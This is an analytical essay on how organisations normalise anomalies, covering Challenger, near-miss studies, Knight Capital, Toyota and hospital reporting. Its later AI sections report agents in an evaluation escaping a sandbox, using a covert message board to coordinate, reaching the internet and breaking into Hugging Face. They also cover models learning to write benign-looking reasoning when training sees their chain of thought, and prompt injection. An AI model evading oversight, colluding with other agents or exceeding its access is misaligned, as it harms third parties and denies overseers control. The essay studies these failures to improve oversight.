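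The 1984 calculation left a margin of about 5%, the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inches. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, compared that with the worst erosion in a field joint, 0.053 inches, and described a margin of two and a half. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

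In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem. A Commission member asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he wanted to close a problem his team was still trying to fix. He answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake and that he had rejected the proposal.

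### Why "within experience" is a weak test

The later reviews often dismissed erosion because it was "within the data base", meaning that earlier flights had survived something similar. This test raises fewer alarms over time, even if the system gets no safer. Suppose every flight damages the rings by a random amount, with no trend. The tenth flight has a one in ten chance of setting a new record for damage, and the 25th has a one in 25 chance. Over 24 flights, fewer than four would set a record on average. An organisation that investigated only new records would investigate less and less often, and might conclude that it was getting the problem under control. If it compared each flight with the original expectation of no damage, it would investigate all 24.

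### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for Challenger's launch the next morning. In the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the booster joints were at 53°F and had some of the worst soot. On the evening of the 27th, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from their testimony.

Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly, and the rings had to seal a moving joint in a fraction of a second. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. But Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, couldn't say how much more dangerous the launch would be. Somebody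 also pointed out that soot had got past the rings on a flight at 75°F.

George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then recommended launching.

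Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening had tried to prove it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Columbia's engineers faced the same demand to prove a danger 17 years later.

Because the anomalies had been accepted before, the engineers had a harder time arguing against the launch. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, they supported their recommendation not to launch with the same data they had previously used to justify launching. Anyone who had accepted that data before could reasonably ask what had changed.

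The managers also compared temperatures only among damaged flights, where no pattern was obvious. Including the undamaged flights would have helped reveal one. The Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. These figures match the damage to field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so engineers had inspected 23 of the 24 flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

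However, the result depends on which joints are counted, because nozzle rings also suffered damage on many warm flights. With both kinds of joint included, 14 flights had damage, and those 14 would include all four of the coldest flights about one time in nine even if temperature had no effect. An engineer with one evening to prepare could have missed the stronger pattern, so the year after the January 1985 flight would have been a better time to look for it.

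### Schedules and summaries

Vaughan doesn't think normalization alone was enough to cause the accident. She also points to a *culture of production*, in which meeting deadlines and saving money were part of doing the job properly. NASA needed regular flights to secure its funding. In her NASA chapter, she notes that the agency did stop flying to repair obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. An ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate didn't get the same time or money.

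She also describes *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's layers and specialties can hide how serious a problem is, even if no one is keeping a secret, because senior people depend on others to analyse it and pass on the conclusion. After the January 1985 flight, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings mentioned low temperature. The Commission found that by the time the briefing reached the top-level review, it had been cut to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and omitted temperature. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, later called the joint's seal "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

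### Did the managers know the danger?

A simpler explanation is that managers understood the danger and took the risk because they were under pressure. The Commission came close to this view when it wrote that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the verdict was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

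In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls expecting to find the "amoral, calculating managers" that the official report seemed to describe. She changed her mind after reading the original documents and finding that the supposed rule violations she examined had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure, though it sounded to outsiders like a casual decision to ignore a requirement. Aerossurance quotes her conclusion that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

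The record best supports her account of the period up to early 1985. NASA and Thiokol supported their decisions with calculations and tests, even if the calculations were poor, and many of the engineers who worried about the joint agreed to keep flying while they looked for a solution.

The last seven months fit her account less well. Mulloy told the Commission that the secondary ring's erosion in April 1985 was something "that we certainly did not understand", yet he waived the launch constraint six times. In July Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill people. Robert Ebeling, who managed part of the booster programme at Thiokol, came to think the company should stop shipping motors, but admitted he hadn't told "the right people". By the night of the call, several engineers no longer considered the risk acceptable, and managers overruled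 them.

That still doesn't show that the managers expected a disaster. Pressure may have influenced which arguments convinced them without making them knowingly gamble with seven lives. Commentators have suspected that the White House pressed for a launch, but Aerossurance notes that nobody has proved it. Whether the managers knew the risk was unacceptable matters for prevention because punishment can deter only those who know.

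### What 24 successful flights could prove

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight independently has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, the chance of 24 successes is (1 − *p*)^24, which falls to 5% when *p* is 11.7%. So with 95% confidence, the record ruled out only loss rates above about 12%, or roughly one flight in nine.

Feynman heard estimates of the loss rate ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The successful flights could hardly distinguish between them:

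| Loss rate per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The likelihood ratio between the first two rows is about 1.3, so 24 successes should barely have shifted anyone from the engineers' estimate towards the managers'. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure with 95% confidence.

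The damaged rings were much better evidence than the shuttle's safe returns. They were not supposed to erode at all, so each eroded ring suggested that the engineers did not fully understand the joint.

### Experiments on near misses

People seem to draw the wrong conclusion from surviving a near miss, even without a launch schedule to meet. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but count near misses as successes. They distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Someone can know the failure statistics and still feel safer after a lucky escape.

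Dillon and Tinsley had students run the daily operations of a wheeled vehicle in a computer simulation, with payoffs that depended on their performance. All the students could look up estimates of wheel damage and received data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about a near miss. Knowing about the near miss made the danger feel smaller and encouraged riskier choices.

One more success should reduce a risk estimate slightly. If a machine has failed in five of 100 runs, another run without a failure lowers the estimate from 5% to 4.95%. But if that run succeeded only because the wind changed, the operators have also learned a way the machine can fail, which may be a good reason to raise the estimate.

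The wording of a near-miss report also affects how careful its readers are afterward. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that, with hazards such as hurricanes, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. For the April 1985 flight, "the joint sealed" and "the first seal failed and gas had begun to erode the last one" would both have been accurate entries, but the second would probably have made readers more careful.

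These experiments tested individuals on short tasks, so they don't show how an organisation changes its standards over several years. But they suggest that such a change can start with an ordinary error of judgment, before anyone is under pressure from a boss.

### "It worked last time" with AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies are normalizing risk by relying on AI agents. Willison quotes the core of the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially under *prompt injection*, when an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. Because nothing usually goes wrong, they relax their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger says they are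 confusing the absence of a successful attack with robust security. Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, agrees with him that this drift is visible in real time.

The statistics support Rehberger's warning about past success. By the same calculation as for the shuttle, an agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without a disaster could still have a disaster rate as high as 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would mean up to 30 disasters daily. The true rate could be even higher, because attackers can change their methods once an agent becomes worth attacking.

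Vaughan's case differs from a lack of attacks, because Challenger's engineers saw damage that their design ruled out, analysed it and accepted it. A company that removes human approval after a year without attacks may only be complacent. It would be normalizing deviance if its own tests had shown that the agent obeyed planted instructions, and it had declared that failure rate acceptable and then judged the next version against it. Rehberger explains convincingly how normalization could happen, but to prove that a particular company has done it, an outsider would need the company's original security requirement, its test results and its reasons for each change.

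The second case concerns a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that it writes out before answering. Safety researchers read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the program that scores the model during training can see the reasoning too, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good while it behaves as badly as before. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes three occasions when this text was visible to the scoring process at Anthropic, in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026):

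- With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear priority about whether to avoid it.
- With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.
- With Claude Mythos Preview, a separate error exposed it in about 8% of training episodes. That error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

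Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the scoring program received would probably have revealed the largest error, if the reader knew what to look for. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples would miss an error only about once in 4,000 tries. At 0.01%, though, they would miss it 99% of the time, and Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of catching it. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes, a check that a computer can run on many more cases. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

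This looks more like repeated error than normalization. People can't accept an anomaly they haven't noticed, and nobody noticed the largest one for a long time. The failure to prevent another exposure after finding the smaller error is closer to normalization. Normalization would have begun if Anthropic had decided that a small exposure was harmless and a wider check therefore unnecessary, but Redwood Research's account contains no evidence of such a decision. Anthropic also disclosed the errors publicly. Redwood notes that keeping the reasoning readable wasn't one of the company's top priorities, so the errors may be weak evidence of how carefully it protects other parts of its safety plan.

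A better test can catch an error that nobody has noticed, but it won't help if staff see the result and call it normal. The published 8% could become a baseline. If a developer approved a later model with 5% exposure because that was lower than last time, it would be repeating NASA's mistake.

### Making acceptance temporary

**Staff should write down the expected behaviour before the system goes into use**, while they have no damage to explain away. For the O-rings, the entry would have been "no hot gas reaches either ring". For an AI agent, it might be "never deletes files outside its working folder". Nobody can foresee every anomaly, so staff should also record an unexpected one as a departure from expected behaviour the first time it appears, and keep that first entry.

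Reviewers should compare each new result with both the original expectation and the previous version's result. Suppose a developer lets each version of an agent wrongly delete files up to 25% more often than the last, because a change that small could be noise. After eight versions, the rate could be about six times as high, even though every version passed.

**Changing an expectation should require a signed reason.** Sometimes the original expectation was wrong and should change. Whoever changes it should sign a statement of what causes the anomaly, how they know, and what result would prove them wrong. "It has happened before without harm" shouldn't be enough. Signatures alone aren't enough either, since NASA had many of them. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, while also being responsible for having the boosters ready to launch. Someone with no responsibility for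 the schedule should sign instead.

**Every acceptance of an anomaly should have an expiry date.** By then, staff must fix the anomaly, stop using the affected part, or justify accepting it again. A short period won't help if renewal is automatic. NASA had to decide on its constraint before every flight and still waived it six times. Renewal should therefore require new evidence about the cause, and the form should show the number of previous renewals.

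An acceptance should also end early if the prediction behind it fails. NASA had accepted erosion based on a calculation that it could reach 0.090 inches, so the 0.171 inches found in a nozzle joint in June 1985 should have ended that acceptance seven months before Challenger. Mulloy's explanation was that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, but this ring never had, and a leak test at lower pressure had missed the fault. The field joints were already tested at the higher pressure. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that the failed analysis of the nozzle joint should have made him suspect the field joint analysis too. Under a strict rule, the acceptances for both joints would have lapsed until someone had redone the analyses.

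An organisation should set short expiry dates only for anomalies that could do serious harm, because staff with hundreds of renewals to sign will stop reading them.

One NASA group did hold to its standards. Feynman found that a separate team tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would. The team treated any error it found as very serious and studied how it had arisen. It had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman advised them to save money by requesting fewer software changes instead.

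## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the system

Even if staff notice an anomaly, report it and refuse to accept it as normal, the system will keep running until the warning reaches someone who has the authority to stop it and does so. OpenAI missed at least three chances to act on such warnings before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026.

### The warnings before the break-in

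OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave agents, which are models equipped with tools, a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym that required them to find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, a group of isolated computers with no direct internet access, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on hard tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

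The agents could install software packages from an internal service. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how the agents turned this service into a message board, where they left notes for agents they were never supposed to contact. The first note dates from 12 May, during training. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did | Time before the break-in |
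|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not publicly known | About 46 days |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | Heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the package service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, blocked the known way in and rebuilt it | 6 days |

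OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight and had a new message board by the following afternoon. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

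Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual use of credentials. A day later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face told them it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

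OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running at the time. But a team of people had already seen the same kind of behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in.

### Testing the explanations

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But a team had seen it in May, and the responders of 27 June, a week before the outage, apparently knew about it too. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, says "should have".

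One possible explanation is that staff trusted the sandbox. OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. People who believed the agents couldn't get out had less reason to watch them. This explains May poorly, because the team had seen agents reach the internet, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent. It fits 27 June better. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so a responder could easily have taken the scanning as a sign that the test was working. If agents scan networks whether or not they are escaping, an alert about scanning is weak evidence of escape. No responder has publicly described their reasoning, so this account of 27 June is an inference.

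OpenAI's preferred explanation is that the behaviour didn't fit neatly into its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. This explanation is convenient for a company because it blames nobody, but it does fit the July response. Security staff found a flaw, blocked it and told the software's maker, as they would have done after a human intruder. They had less reason to ask why independent agents were working together, or whether the same agents would look for another flaw. The explanation fits the silence after May less well, since any security team has a category for forbidden internet access. OpenAI also had somewhere to send the report. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on detecting and triaging safety incidents, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that the response plan accepted reports from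 employees as well as automated monitors.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes e-mails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in, saying they were worried about how OpenAI was monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

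These e-mails concern monitoring in general, and nothing published links them to the sighting in May. The model that did most of the hacking was also an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part. According to a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them. Still, if executives had already told people that testing must not slow down, someone on call would have found it harder to recommend stopping a test.

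Fear of speaking up is the explanation with the least support. The two employees wrote to the top of the company, and automated tools raised the alarms on 27 June and 5 July, so those alarms didn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion hasn't resolved. The dismissal of three safety researchers came months later, so it can't have silenced anyone in May. But the team that saw the message board may have had its own reasons for caution, and a written policy doesn't show how safe the team's members felt speaking up.

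Perhaps nobody thought the messages were important. Willison (2026) could see how a developer "might miss that a tiny subset" of its agents were leaving one another messages. That is a fair defence of people who never saw them, but the team in May did. The team may have taken them for the odd cheating that developers often find in training and try to patch. If so, the team failed to recognise what the behaviour could lead to, possibly without any time pressure or fear.

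### What nobody has explained

The published reports don't make clear why the May observation went no further. METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's inquiry would exclude the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the team told a manager who dismissed the warning, sent it to the wrong department, or never sent it, and each of these failures would need a different fix.

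OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. Most of what has come out since then concerns other incidents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. On 16 September it published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its rules for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published an account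 of what happened to the May warning.

Such an account would need three facts: whom the team told, what those people understood, and whether anyone searched for the earlier sighting on 27 June or 5 July. OpenAI could publish them without naming anyone.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's August plan changes several parts of the route from a warning to a decision. It is adding these rules to its existing incident plan, and some were still in development when it announced them:

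- **Triggers.** A list will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how urgently. It includes attempts to get around a boundary, and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- **Responders.** The plan will specify which teams must take part, including security and safety staff.
- **Authority.** It will settle who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, and approve a restart.
- **Time limit.** For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

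The triggers would have covered both things the team saw in May. Its members wouldn't have had to decide whether notes between agents were a security problem, an alignment problem or a curiosity, because the notes would have been on the list of things to escalate.

The rule on authority addresses a weakness visible in OpenAI's description of 27 June, when on-call staff "advised" that the evaluation could continue. It isn't clear whom they advised, or whether anyone else considered the question. If a responder can only give advice, she may assume that a manager will decide, while the manager assumes that she would have stopped anything dangerous.

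### Who has to prove what

The time limit reverses the burden of proof. Before Columbia's last re-entry, managers wouldn't act unless engineers could show that the wing was damaged. The engineers couldn't, so the mission went on as planned. Under OpenAI's rule, responders have to pause the activity if they can't find out what is happening in time.

Suppose a developer gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which five are real. Within 30 minutes of each alert, responders manage to confirm two of the real ones and clear 60 of the false ones. The other 38, three real and 35 false, are still unresolved at that point.

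| | Stop only if someone shows danger | Stop unless someone shows the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers stopped | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Needless pauses | 0 | 35 |
| Cost of needless pauses at $20,000 each | $0 | $700,000 |

Only 8% of the unresolved alerts are real, so a responder who says "it's probably nothing" will usually be right. Pausing the system for all of them costs $700,000 in needless stops and catches three more dangers, at about $233,000 each. That is cheap for catching a break-in at another company, but expensive for catching a corrupted test score.

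The rule also gives the developer a reason to improve its tools. If responders could clear 85 of the false alerts within 30 minutes, there would be only ten needless pauses, and the cost per extra danger would fall to about $67,000. Under the opposite rule, unresolved alerts never lead to a pause, so clearing false alerts faster wouldn't prevent any pauses, and a team that can't see what its agents are doing could keep running them.

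The example assumes that responders never clear a real alert by mistake. A responder facing a deadline and an angry research team may decide too quickly that an alert is false. A developer can also avoid pauses by classing fewer alerts as severe. It would help to have someone outside the research team read a sample of the cleared alerts, and to count how many alerts staff downgrade.

The new rule's effect also depends on what counts as a "false positive". On 27 June the responders knew the alert was real, because they had traced it to agents doing something they weren't supposed to do, but they judged that the evaluation could continue. If "false positive" includes real behaviour that a responder considers harmless, they could have made the same decision under the new rule. A stricter definition would let them clear an alert only if the behaviour didn't happen or someone had authorised it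 beforehand.

### What a pause costs

AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that in OpenAI's earlier monitoring, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and none triggered an alert at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts occurred because staff were deliberately testing the system. If only the highest level leads to a pause, pauses might be rare. The monitor also caught every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels.

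But that monitoring focused on agents that staff used for coding. Hacking evaluations will probably set off many more alerts, because the assigned task already looks like an attack. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20% during development, which is a lot even without any false alarms.

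Stopping late can disrupt far more work than stopping early. A pause on 27 June would have affected one evaluation. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work on the model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Not all of this was due to the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and it had separately judged that another model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

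An early pause might not have been enough either. OpenAI halted its hacking evaluations after the July outage and restarted them two days after opening the investigation. It had closed the way in that it knew about but didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing, and they soon found another. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI, lists the speed of the restart among the safety decisions that employees made, and argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must ultimately answer for the handling of the incident.

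The burden of proof should therefore also apply to restarting. Whoever wants to restart a system should have to explain the behaviour that led to the pause and search for earlier sightings of it. On 7 July, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it had fixed the flaw, but not that it knew why the agents were looking for flaws and that they had stopped. After the break-in, OpenAI became stricter and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking evaluations to resume.

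### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

A rule about alerts works only if somebody receives the alerts. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, explained the loss in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new software for handling customers' orders, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. A setting that the new software used reactivated an old, abandoned function on that server, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that they had already been filled. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails about an error that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

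Once trading began, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the problem to those servers.

The order doesn't show that anyone ignored the e-mails because they trusted the system. Nobody had the job of reading them, and sceptical staff could have missed them just as easily. If the first e-mail had paged someone with orders to halt the launch unless she could explain the error within 30 minutes, Knight would have halted it at about 8:31, an hour before it could lose any money.

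The time limit has to match how fast the damage grows. After 9:30, a 30-minute limit would have been far too long for Knight, which lost an average of about $10 million a minute, or around $300 million in half an hour. It would have been short enough for OpenAI's agents, which needed almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to control over several groups of machines, but faster agents may leave less time. OpenAI is working on ways to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

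### Toyota's line-stop cord

For decades, Toyota has given factory workers a way to stop production. A worker who sees a defect, or can't finish a task properly, pulls a cord above the assembly line. This lights a sign, called an *andon*, and brings a team leader. The line keeps moving at first, but it stops if the leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section.

This resembles OpenAI's time limit, because production stops by default unless someone resolves the problem in time. But a worker can pull the cord to ask for help without having to show that the problem is worth stopping production for, and most requests cause little disruption. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped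 the line.

Such frequent use also protects the person who pulls the cord, because asking for help becomes a routine part of her job. An employee who stops a system once in ten years will have to explain herself to everyone. John Shook worked for Toyota when it opened a joint factory with General Motors in California in 1984. In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), he writes that a General Motors manager asked whether Toyota really meant to give workers the right to stop the line, and was told that workers would have an obligation to stop it.

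Most of the workers had come from the General Motors factory that previously occupied the site, where quality and absenteeism had been terrible. Both improved quickly under Toyota's system. The improvement can't all be credited to the cord, because Toyota also changed training, teamwork and job security. Shook helped to introduce these changes, so he isn't a neutral witness.

Toyota didn't always stop the line. When the Georgetown plant had trouble with faulty seats, workers pulled the cord and tagged the car, but the line kept going and staff replaced the seat later. Managers thought waiting for a new seat would take too long, and the car could be finished without one. The exception was sensible for a torn seat cover, but it also let the fault keep recurring while unfinished cars piled up outside, and the plant still lost production.

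An AI developer can't copy Toyota's cord exactly. A car worker can usually see the defect in front of her, and a short stop on the line reduces output by a few cars. Pausing a large training run can leave thousands of expensive chips idle, though staff can often resume it from a saved copy. A developer could start with the less disruptive half of the method and let any employee call a named responder about a running system without first showing that anything is wrong.

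OpenAI's published rules don't clearly go that far. The 30-minute limit applies to severe alerts from its monitors, while OpenAI promises only that staff will triage and escalate what employees notice "appropriately". The earliest known warning in the Hugging Face case came from people. If an employee reports behaviour on the list of triggers, the same 30-minute limit should apply as for an automated alert. Some employees will be mistaken and stop an experiment for an afternoon, but a developer could limit the disruption by pausing only the run the employee was watching.

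## Testing whether few reports mean few faults

Rules for acting on warnings help only if warnings arrive. A month without reports looks the same in the log whether the system worked well or staff saw trouble and said nothing. To tell the difference, an organisation has to estimate what share of anomalies staff report.

### Hospital units with more errors on record

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed or could have harmed patients. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

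The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days and was higher where staff thought better of their nurse manager and their unit. Its correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Differences in how ill the patients were didn't explain this. Edmondson interprets it to mean that people in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, so investigators heard about more of them.

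A second researcher, who knew neither the survey answers nor the error rates, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". Drug harm that involved no human error was unrelated to leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units just gave riskier drugs.

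The study covered only eight units, though. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for those that chart review also found. Edmondson's explanation predicts this difference, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which could be chance. Nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made, so the study can't show that the open units were safer. It does show that a manager who ranked the units by recorded errors might have punished the best-led ones.

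Researchers still use counts of reported errors as outcomes. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, examined how safety practices and trusted leaders affect reported medication errors. If trusted leaders cause nurses to make fewer errors but report a larger share of them, the first effect lowers the count and the second raises it, and researchers can't separate the two from the count alone.

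### How much goes unreported

Researchers have measured the gap more directly in medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the harmful drug reactions found by an intensive search with those reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

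That range greatly affects what a count means. Thirty reports would represent about 500 reactions if 94% went unreported, about 170 if 82% did, and 1,500 if 98% did.

People don't reliably report serious cases either. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. These figures are at least twenty years old and concern reports to outside bodies, so an AI developer shouldn't apply them to its own staff. But they show how wrong an organisation could be in assuming that people report most of what they see.

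Faults go unreported for several reasons. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals knew and believed. Lack of time matters too. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), Anita Tucker watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals, all recommended for their nursing. Something went wrong about once an hour for each nurse, usually a missing supply, drug or piece of information. The nurses worked around more than nine in ten of these failures, for example by borrowing from the next unit, without telling anyone who might have fixed the cause.

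Most of those nurses had no mistake of their own to hide, so a promise of immunity would have changed little. They were short of time, and other nurses admired people who coped alone. Staff who restart a trusted program whenever it freezes may leave the freezes unreported for the same reasons.

### Planting faults

An organisation can measure its reporting rate by planting faults and counting how many are reported. If someone puts 20 wrong totals into accounts that staff will handle, and staff report six, the estimated reporting rate is 30%. If staff also reported 30 real anomalies in that period, there were probably about 100 in total.

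Planting 20 faults gives only a rough estimate. Six reports out of 20 are consistent with a true reporting rate from about 12% to 54%, which would put the number of real anomalies between 55 and 250. With 100 planted faults and 30 reports, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%, but planting and removing 100 faults is a lot of work.

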